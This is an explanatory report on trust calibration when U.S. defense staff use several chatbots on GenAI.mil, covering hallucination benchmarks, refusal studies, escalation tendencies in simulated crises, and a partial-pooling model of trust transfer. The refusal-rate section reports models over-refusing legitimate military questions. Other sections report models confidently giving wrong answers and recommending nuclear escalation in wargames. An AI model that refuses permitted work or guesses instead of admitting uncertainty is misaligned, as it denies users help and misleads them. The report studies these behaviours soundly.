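# Trusting several AI chatbots at once in defense organizations: when confidence in one tool carries over to another

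## Which AI chatbots do defense staff use side by side, and what does it mean to trust one correctly?

Military and civilian staff of the U.S. Defense Department now do some of their paperwork with AI chatbots, programs that answer typed questions and draft text. Since August 31, 2026, they have had three on one page of GenAI.mil, the department's own site for AI tools: Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, and Grok for Government, a federal version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A logistics officer filing a transportation request, for example, might ask which paragraph of a regulation governs it. Any of the three will answer confidently within seconds. The officer then has to decide how closely to check the answer, and whether it matters that the officer has used Gemini since the winter and the other two for a week.

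That last point raises the problem of trust transfer, in which a person's trust in one tool changes because of their experience with, or beliefs about, another. Researchers have studied this with simpler automated aids and, more recently, with AI systems. No published study appears to have measured it among military staff who choose between chatbots, so most of what we can say about this officer comes from related research.

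The Department of Defense is also called the Department of War. President Trump rebranded it by executive order in 2025, though an official change requires an act of Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Official releases use the new name.

### How a chatbot produces a fluent error

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates which word or fragment of a word comes next. Its developer sets the function's internal numbers by training it on a huge amount of writing, then trains it further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to instructions instead of just continuing a document. To answer the officer's question, the software feeds the question to the model, adds a likely next word or fragment to the text, and repeats this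 until the answer is complete.

The model does not look facts up in that basic loop. If a fact appeared many times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. But when asked for a paragraph number in a rarely quoted regulation, the model still produces something that looks like one, because that is what normally follows such a question. The number may be wrong, and the sentence around it reads just as smoothly either way. Engineers call these errors hallucinations. Further training can make them more common if graders give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, because guessing then never lowers the score. A human colleague who is out of their depth will often hesitate or write vaguely, but the model's smooth wording doesn't give readers that useful cue.

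Vendors reduce the problem by adding a search step. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model before it writes its answer. A similar step can bring in web pages. Gemini for Government has both, and in the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), officials said the combination dramatically reduces the risk of hallucinations but gave no error rate. The search step also allows new kinds of error. The software may retrieve a superseded edition of the regulation, or the model may write a sentence that the retrieved passage does not support. Someone still has to check the answer against the sources it cites.

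### Model, tool and platform

The officer always uses a language model as part of a tool, meaning the whole product, which also includes the vendor's instructions to the model, its document search, its filters and its interface. A platform, such as GenAI.mil, is a site that offers several tools behind one login. Tools also have guardrails, which are limits on what they will do. These limits may come from the model's training, filters, instructions or a contract.

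Reporters who cover these systems confuse the platform with the chatbots on it. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, put a question to Gemini for the Pentagon's news service and reported what "GenAI replied." *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called GenAI.mil "a new chatbot." The confusion mattered little while the platform held one tool. Now that it holds three, a user who thinks of "GenAI" as a single thing cannot attribute a bad result to the chatbot that produced it.

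A tool can also keep its name while its model changes. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported on April 27 that the department was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed on May 19, the day Google released it to the public, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the think tank CNAS by Joshua Marcuse, a director at Google Public Sector. So the officer's "Gemini" gained three new models in little more than three weeks. ChatGPT Mil opened with a model named GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would come soon. Mistakes that the officer learned to watch for in March may be gone by June, and new ones may have appeared. Even a person who stays with one tool has to decide how much of their experience with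 the old version applies to the new one.

Several tools can also share a model. The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a separate site from the company Ask Sage, uses Google's Gemini and models from OpenAI, Mistral and others, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The same Gemini model could answer the officer's question well in one tool and badly in the other if only one of them searched the right regulation.

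### What it means to trust a tool correctly

In research on automation, trust is a person's expectation that a tool will do a given task correctly. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects the tool's output. People usually rely more on tools they trust more, but not always. An officer with an hour left before a deadline may accept an answer from a tool that seems unreliable, while unit rules may require another officer to check a tool that has never failed.

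Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right on the task at hand. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output or redoing it needlessly.

In a hypothetical example, the officer asks each of two tools 100 questions about regulations. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes, and a wrong answer that goes unnoticed takes 60 minutes to fix later.

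| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Repair time if the officer accepts everything | 300 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Checking time if the officer checks everything | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |

The officer does best to accept A's answers and check B's. If the officer has correctly learned that A is right 95 percent of the time and expects the same of B, accepting B's answers loses 700 minutes more than checking them would have. If the officer has instead learned that B is right 80 percent of the time and expects the same of A, checking A's answers loses 200 minutes more than accepting them would have. Trust transfer does harm in both cases, but with these numbers overreliance wastes much more time.

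In general, a check is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the time lost to a missed error is greater than the time the check takes. Here a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, so the break-even point is 5/60, or about 8 percent of answers wrong. This assumes that a check always finds the error and that fixing it on the spot takes no time. If a missed error wastes ten hours instead, the break-even point drops below 1 percent and the officer should check both tools. A person whose trust in a good tool is perfectly calibrated can therefore still be right to verify every line it produces.

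Calibrating trust is harder than the table suggests, because the officer does not start out knowing what is in the first row. An officer who accepts every answer learns about errors only when they cause trouble. One who spot-checks ten of B's answers has about a one in nine chance of finding all ten correct, and may well then conclude that B is as good as A.

The first row also applies to only one kind of task. A tool might make almost no errors when summarizing a document the officer pastes in but be poor at finding the governing paragraph by itself, so a single overall impression of it would be wrong for both jobs. Some users already sort tools by task. A defense official told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that they liked Gemini for searching and for pulling material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for work that is mostly text. This is one anonymous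 official's untested impression on launch day, but it is the right kind of judgment because it is about a particular tool on a particular task.

People can also form expectations of a tool without any record of its performance. When GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that AI "should be your teammate" and that he expected everyone to log in and use it. Lopez described a reminder in the tool to double-check everything for accuracy, then added that Hegseth himself had "provided that validation." Hegseth's message was about how much staff should use the tool, and the officer cannot learn from such an endorsement how many paragraph numbers will be wrong.

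Brand names work in a similar way. In announcing ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War promised "a familiar commercial experience" inside a secure environment. People who use ChatGPT at home will already have an opinion of it. But the defense official told Nextgov that engineers had built the military version to be separate from the commercial one. Its model, search and filters may all differ from those of the version people know. Early in 2026, months before ChatGPT Mil opened, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* quoted an expert who saw "a risk of overconfidence" in AI systems that can be quite unreliable.

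### What GenAI.mil offers

The department opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini as its only tool. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government went live on August 31, 2026. Some earlier reports give the impression that all three were available months before, when the department had only announced plans to add the other two. It signed an agreement with xAI in December and announced it in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Hegseth said Grok would go live later that month, according to Air University, and early in 2026 the trade outlet MeriTalk listed xAI's product as already on the platform. The department announced its partnership with OpenAI on February 9, the same day OpenAI published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Work on a version of ChatGPT fit for the department's sensitive data only began that February, according to Nextgov. On the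 day ChatGPT launched, Nextgov also reported that no formal deployment of xAI's tool had followed the agreement. The Grok release came out later that day.

For almost nine months, anything staff learned on GenAI.mil about how far to believe a chatbot came from using Gemini.

A Pentagon official put the number of unique GenAI.mil users at 1.1 million at the start of February, in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The count had passed 1.3 million by May 1, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on the department's chief AI officer, put it at 1.7 million in early July. The Department of War was still giving 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million personnel, when it launched Grok at the end of August. Marcuse, whose employer supplies Gemini, put the same 1.7 million at 42 percent of the defense population, which implies a base of about 4 million. *GenAI.mil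 saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the newest figure on September 24, within a month of the two launches, though the timing alone does not prove that the new tools caused the increase.

A count of unique users includes anyone who has tried the platform once, so it doesn't show how much experience they have. According to the department's figures from May, over 1.3 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. If that means 20 to 100 million, the average user had typed roughly 15 to 75 prompts, spread over every kind of task. Heavy users will have typed far more, but a typical user has little basis for judging how often Gemini makes mistakes on one particular task, let alone for comparing it with a newly added chatbot.

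Defense staff use these chatbots mostly for office work. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, and market research and supply chain management for Grok. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The department says it also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the platform in June. An officer with a question about a regulation can therefore use either a specialized search tool or a general chatbot on the same platform.

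In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez described the expanded platform as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion" and noted that free training is available for each tool.

All three tools have the same official grade, Impact Level 5 (IL5), which is easy to misread. The department's Impact Levels rate how securely a computing environment stores and processes data. Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive information that is not classified, including controlled unclassified information, which staff may not release freely. A person who once helped prepare models for the platform described the process to Nextgov as arduous. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

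The IL5 grade therefore covers where the officer's data goes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, added that ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on it. The grade has no bearing on whether the answer about the transportation request is correct. The department's launch announcement could lead readers to confuse security with reliability, since it put the security certification and the promise of reliable outputs in neighboring sentences of one paragraph. Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok all hold the same grade, so it could not help anyone choose between them even if it did measure quality.

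### Chatbots outside GenAI.mil

Many staff had used a chatbot at work before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. More than 80,000 people tried it within three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time the Air Force announced that it would close on December 31, 2025, to make way for GenAI.mil. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Users therefore formed their opinions of NIPRGPT without knowing whose model produced its answers. Some may have moved to GenAI.mil and assumed Gemini was new to them when they had already used it for a year.

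The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns. It already had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, first deployed in the spring of 2024. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* reports that CamoGPT has 75,000 users and describes versions for both unclassified and classified networks. The Army also had the Ask Sage workspace. In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office paid Ask Sage another $10 million to extend that workspace to the combatant commands and key Pentagon offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

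By February 2026 every military service except the Coast Guard had named GenAI.mil as its main AI platform, but older tools remained available. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in late January that the Army was keeping both CamoGPT and the Ask Sage workspace. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users. The Marine Corps also chose GenAI.mil, but the U.S. Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* lets Marines use CamoGPT and other systems that meet government requirements. The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, was still refining its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, while its members could reach GenAI.mil on their government devices. If those arrangements still hold, a soldier may have five chatbots at work, one of which offers a choice of models.

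Classified work takes place on separate networks, with separate tools. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which a reporter for Breaking Defense described in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight companies develop models, but the department describes Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure providers, so the agreements may not provide eight different chatbots. Some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The department did not say when staff could use any of the tools.

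Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, explained the purpose on CNBC that morning. He said it was irresponsible to depend on any one partner, and that the department had found that one partner did not want to work with it on the department's terms. He was plainly referring to Anthropic, whose Claude was already in use on classified networks and which the administration was trying to remove. His remedy was "diversity of supply." This is an argument about contracts, and it holds whichever company's model makes fewer mistakes, so people on the classified networks can expect new tools to arrive and familiar ones to leave for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

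## How much do the tools differ in accuracy and in what they refuse?

People who compare answers from the leading chatbots barely prefer one vendor to another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The points work like chess ratings, so a 22-point gap means that users would pick Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. An officer who tried several chatbots for a week could reasonably conclude that they are much the same.

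Tests with known right answers show much larger differences, and the vendors rank differently depending on what is measured. All the tests below used public versions of the models. No published benchmark appears to cover Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government, so these figures can show how much such tools may differ, but the officer can't use them to choose one.

### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

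Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 3,000 factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company asks a model each question once and allows no search or other tools, so the test measures what the model can recall from training.

Accuracy on this test is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of giving a partial answer or admitting that it did not know. A model with a hallucination rate of 90 percent may therefore still answer most questions correctly.

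Suppose two models each face 100 questions and each get 60 right:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 36 of 40, or 90% | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| Share of the answers given that are correct | 60 of 96, or 63% | 60 of 64, or 94% |

X and Y have the same accuracy, but an officer should check all of X's answers and can accept Y's without checking. With the earlier example's figures, checking is worthwhile once more than about 8 percent of answers are wrong. About 38 percent of X's answers are wrong, compared with about 6 percent of Y's. The officer will still have to find another source for the 36 questions Y doesn't answer.

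Real models differ nearly as much. In late 2026, a different model led on each of three measures from the test's 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

Fable 5.1's published net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Fable gave about nine more correct answers per hundred than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. The extra correct answers may be worth having for someone who checks every answer anyway. If answers are accepted unchecked, Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a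 right one does good, which is hard to imagine when the question is about a regulation that governs a shipment.

These positions are recent. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it hallucinated comparatively little, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did because of their accuracy. Grok 4 was the most accurate model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead days later, but with a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Anyone who learned then that Claude is cautious and Gemini guesses would have had the two reversed within a year, at least for the leading models. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable, but a drop from 88 percent to 4 or 11 percent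 is too large for that to explain much of it.

OpenAI's models changed just as abruptly between two releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accuracy had risen by four points. But the new model scored about 45 rating points lower on a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, where it also took far fewer steps. An officer whose tool was updated from Sol to Astra could find it less likely to make up answers about regulations but somewhat worse at drafting staff products. ChatGPT Mil launched with a different model, GPT-5.4 Terra, so neither hallucination rate applies to it directly.

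Overall scores do not show any of this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 that month on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Coding makes up a quarter of the current index and science another quarter, while AA-Omniscience counts for 15 percent. Most defense staff will not use a chatbot for coding or science. One of the nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, is closer to office work because the model has to complete business tasks across simulated email, spreadsheet and sales software. GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on it, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60. On that evidence, Grok handles office tasks about as well as ChatGPT, though the test has almost nothing to do with recalling a paragraph number.

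*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. The researchers wrote the questions with the help of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and people checked each one against the source text. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Average scores ran from 81.1 percent for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1. The published scores include no Grok model.

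With 519 questions, a score near 95 percent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the test can separate the leading models from the weakest ones but can't rank the leading models. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning than on weapons control. The format also made the test easier, because the models chose from a short list that contained the right answer, and the officer with a transportation request has no such list. Someone guessing among the three options in the sample questions would score 33 percent.

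### Asking the same question twice

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word instead of the most likely one. Artificial Analysis normally sets temperature to 0.6 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and to zero for the rest. Setting it to zero removes most of the chance. Staff who use a finished tool generally can't see this setting.

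A model's average score doesn't show how consistent it is. One model might always get the same 80 questions out of 100 right, while another has an 80 percent chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. Both average 80 percent. If the officer asks the second model the same question five times, it will be right all five times only about a third of the time, so the officer will often notice that its answers disagree. The first model will give the same wrong answer all five times on 20 of the questions, and the repetition will only make the officer more confident in that answer.

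Published results rarely show whether a model succeeds reliably on some tasks or inconsistently on all of them. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at each of 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 31 percent of attempts. It might have done 31 of the tasks perfectly every time, or each of the 100 tasks perfectly once or twice in five tries. A user could learn which tasks to hand over only in the first case. On another test, with 80 data-analysis tasks, the company counts a task only if the model succeeds on all five runs, which is much closer to what a person relying on the tool needs to know. AA-Omniscience allows one attempt per question, so it provides no evidence on consistency.

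Two officers can therefore ask the same tool the same question, get different answers, and form opposite opinions of it.

### Refusals of military requests

Vendors train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons or planning violence, but armed forces have legitimate reasons to ask about both. To measure these refusals, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had U.S. Army veterans write 221 questions without AI help for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). The main question writer had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to make a model refuse.

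The researchers put them to 31 public models. They counted outright refusals separately from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or offers only generalities, and from blank replies. These are the results for some models from the vendors that defense staff know:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
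| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

GPT 5.2 refused nearly everything. The ranking of the others depends on whether one counts only outright refusals or also deflections and empty responses. Grok 4 refused less often than Gemini 3 Flash but deflected more, so the two answered almost the same share of questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the fewest outright refusals in the table but returned nothing for one question in eight.

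The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast may matter most to someone forming an opinion of "Grok," because the model's refusals doubled when it reasoned before answering. Grok for Government offers Auto, Fast and Expert modes, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. Nobody has published a test of whether those modes differ in the same way, but if they do, an officer could change how strict the tool is by changing a menu setting.

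Which tool answers more also depends on the questions. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was 16 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues also had a model generate 1,047 military questions, which they consider less realistic. Grok answered only 13.9 percent of those, while Gemini answered 43.8 percent, about the same as its rate on the veterans' questions.

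These numbers warrant caution. All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue in the paper that armed forces need specialized ones. Their software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matches to another model to judge, so a vague reply without such a phrase would count as an answer. They also did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that made up a procedure would get the same credit as one that gave the correct one.

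Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals, under 2 percent, on their 519 questions. The two results are compatible because Johns and colleagues removed violent wording from their questions by hand, while the veterans looked for questions that would cause trouble. Even with that wording removed, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent."

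An ordinary user will see neither of these refusal rates. If one in 50 of an officer's questions resembled the veterans' questions, and a tool refused those at GPT 5.2's rate but answered all the others, it would refuse about 1.9 percent of the officer's questions. At Grok 4's rate, it would refuse about 0.9 percent. Someone who mostly drafts transportation requests might never notice the difference, but an instructor who writes lessons on explosives would notice it quickly.

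### Leanings in advice

Some differences between models can't be checked against a correct answer. A planner who asks for options in a crisis may get more forceful suggestions from one model than from another, and may have no way to tell that the first model tends to be more forceful.

Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The recommendations also varied with the countries involved. Vendors have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the study showed that models can differ consistently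 in their advice on the same situation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used newer models and a longer exercise. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and in 95 percent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. A staff officer who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it the cautious one. The percentages should not be given much weight, because 21 games are few and playing a leader in a game is very different from advising a real staff. The effect of the deadline is more useful, because it suggests that even a correct impression of a model's leaning may not hold when the question is framed differently.

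The same model, GPT-5.2, refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions. Evidently, a model that refuses many questions can still make unrestrained recommendations when it is playing a role.

### Why one model behaves differently in two tools

All these researchers tested models more or less directly. But defense staff use tools built around models, and the added software can change each of the results above.

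Every tool sends the model instructions that the user does not see. One added line could prevent many guesses by telling the model to answer only from the attached regulation and to say so if it finds nothing there. Staff can also add their own instructions. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot set up for a particular job, and Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks." Two colleagues who both say they use ChatGPT may therefore be using it with quite different instructions.

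With document search, a model has to find a fact and report it faithfully instead of recalling it, and it may be better at one task than the other. Google DeepMind (2025) scores factual accuracy separately for answers from memory, from web search, from supplied documents and about images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55 percent with search but by only 35 percent from memory, so users who relied mostly on search would have seen a bigger improvement. The hallucination rates in AA-Omniscience come from tests without search, so they probably overstate how often a tool with good document search will invent a regulation. They are more relevant when the search finds nothing and the model answers anyway.

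Filters outside the model can block a request or a reply. FitzGerald and colleagues, who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, suspect that filters caused its blank replies. They point out that an operator can remove a filter much more easily than retrain a model. The same Claude model might therefore answer some of the questions that got blank replies if it were used in another tool.

Contracts can also relax guardrails. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards under their agreements for unclassified military systems. Anthropic would not lift certain restrictions on Claude and was particularly concerned about mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. One person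 told Axios that this demand hardly mattered for unclassified work, where people would mostly be making slides.

Axios did not specify which safeguards the three companies had lifted. This matters because a vendor can quickly change its usage rules or switch off a filter, but refusals learned in training remain unless the vendor supplies a differently trained model. ChatGPT Mil may well refuse fewer military questions than the public GPT 5.2 did, but no one has published how many fewer. Lifting safeguards is also no evidence of accuracy, since a tool that will now discuss explosives may have no better information about them than before.

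### What the user notices

When a tool refuses a request, the officer knows at once that it hasn't done the job, but a wrong paragraph number isn't obvious from the answer itself. Deflections fall in between, because a hurried reader can mistake a page of generalities for an answer.

This skews what people learn from using a tool. If the officer checks one in ten answers from Models X and Y, the officer sees four admissions of ignorance and probably three or four errors from X, or about eight failures in 100 questions. From Y, the officer sees 36 admissions and probably no errors. Y seems more than four times as bad, although X gave nine times as many wrong answers.

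The officer could also make the opposite mistake, taking a tool's refusal to discuss weapons as a sign of care and assuming it would also say when it was unsure of a regulation. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused almost all of the veterans' questions, yet when the later GPT-5.6 Sol did not get a factual question right, it gave a wrong answer 92 percent of the time. These results come from different versions and different tests, so they do not prove that one model had both habits. They do make it unsafe to assume that a tool that often refuses will also admit when it is unsure.

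When a tool declines with "I can't help with that," it is usually following a rule about the subject, and the refusal has no bearing on whether its other answers are right. "I couldn't find that in the regulation" is at least some evidence that the tool can decline to guess. The officer would still have to check some of its answers to find out how often it declines when it should.

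## How much should experience with one tool tell you about another?

Suppose the officer has checked 100 of Tool A's answers about regulations, found 95 correct, and has never used Tool B. A's record is some evidence about B, because vendors build their language models by similar methods and from much the same kinds of text. But it would be careless to expect B to be right 95 percent of the time too. A sensible estimate for B lies between what the officer expected before using either tool and what they saw from A. Statisticians use a standard method called partial pooling to calculate it.

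### Partial pooling

A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, explains the method with 18 baseball players and their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, or 40 percent. With "no pooling", an analyst treats the players as unrelated and predicts that Clemente will keep hitting 40 percent. With "complete pooling", the analyst treats all players as equally good and predicts 27 percent for everyone. Partial pooling gives each player an estimate between those two, and the more the players seem to differ, the closer each estimate stays to the player's own record. Over the rest of the season, Clemente got a hit in 127 of 367 at-bats, or 35 percent.

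The officer has a harder problem because B has no record. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested a comparable case using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota houses. He left out one county at a time and predicted its average from the other counties. The typical error was 0.50 (on a logarithmic scale) with complete pooling and 0.40 with partial pooling. Predicting an unmeasured county was impossible without pooling. Some of the improvement probably came from a soil uranium reading for each county, which the partial-pooling model used and the complete-pooling model apparently did not. The officer can also look for similar facts about B, such as whether it searches the current regulations, before checking any of its answers.

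### Working out the estimate

Treat each tool's accuracy on the task as the sum of two parts: a level that all such tools share, and the tool's own departure from it. The calculation needs five quantities:

- m is the accuracy the officer expected before using any tool.
- V is the variance of the officer's belief about the shared level. It is large if they have little idea how good chatbots are in general.
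- D is the variance between tools.
- S is the sampling variance, which allows for luck in which answers the officer happened to check.
- y is the accuracy the officer saw on A.

The surprise in A's record is y − m. It could come from the shared level, from A itself or from luck, and its total variance is V + D + S. The first two sources affect the estimate for A, but only the first affects the estimate for B. Each estimate therefore moves by the relevant share of the surprise:

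Estimate for A = m + (V + D)/(V + D + S) × (y − m)

Estimate for B = m + V/(V + D + S) × (y − m)

Dividing one movement by the other shows that B's estimate should move V/(V + D) as far as A's.

Say the officer expected 80 percent accuracy, so m = 0.80, and then saw 95 percent, so y = 0.95. For 100 answers from a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, S is 0.8 × 0.2/100, or 0.0016. The values of V and D below are illustrative. Their square roots, in brackets, give the typical size of the difference in percentage points.

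| | Tools are alike | Tools are unlike |
|---|---|---|
| V, uncertainty about the shared level | 0.01 (10 points) | 0.0009 (3 points) |
| D, variance between tools | 0.0009 (3 points) | 0.01 (10 points) |
| Estimate for A | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Estimate for B | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| B's movement as a share of A's | 92% | 8% |

The officer has the same evidence in both columns and so rates A the same in both, at slightly below 95 percent because A may have been lucky. But A's good record should raise the officer's confidence in B almost as much as in A in one case, and hardly at all in the other.

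More experience with A does not solve this. If the officer checked many thousands of A's answers and 95 percent were correct, S would shrink almost to zero and the estimate for A would rise to 0.95. In the unlike case, the estimate for B would still be 0.81, give or take about 10 points. Someone who has become an expert on Gemini through a year of daily work may still have little idea how often another chatbot is wrong.

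*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) applies a stricter standard, counting any carryover of belief from one task to the next as a departure from rationality. In the study, people used one simulated AI system for three different tasks. For every 10 points of extra confidence after one task, they raised their expectations for the next by 3 to 4 points. The researchers had set the three accuracy levels, so they knew that success on one task had no bearing on the next, but the participants had to learn this from the system's answers. By the formula above, zero carryover is right only when V is zero, meaning the person is already certain of the general level. A carryover of 3 or 4 points in 10 would be correct if V were about half as large as D. Whether a person has transferred too much trust therefore depends on what they could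 have known about how alike the tools or tasks were.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Now suppose that B is in fact right only 75 percent of the time. The officer, used to A, checks one answer in ten from each. With the costs used earlier, 5 minutes for a check and 60 for an error that goes unnoticed, 100 answers from each tool work out like this:

| | Tool A, 95% correct | Tool B, 75% correct |
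|---|---|---|
| Errors missed when checking one in ten | 4 or 5 | 22 or 23 |
| Total time lost when checking one in ten | 320 minutes | 1,400 minutes |
| Total time lost when checking everything | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |

The officer loses 15 hours by treating B like A instead of checking everything B writes. An officer who started with B and rechecks every answer from A loses three hours. This second loss is easier to overlook because nothing goes wrong and the checking feels like diligence.

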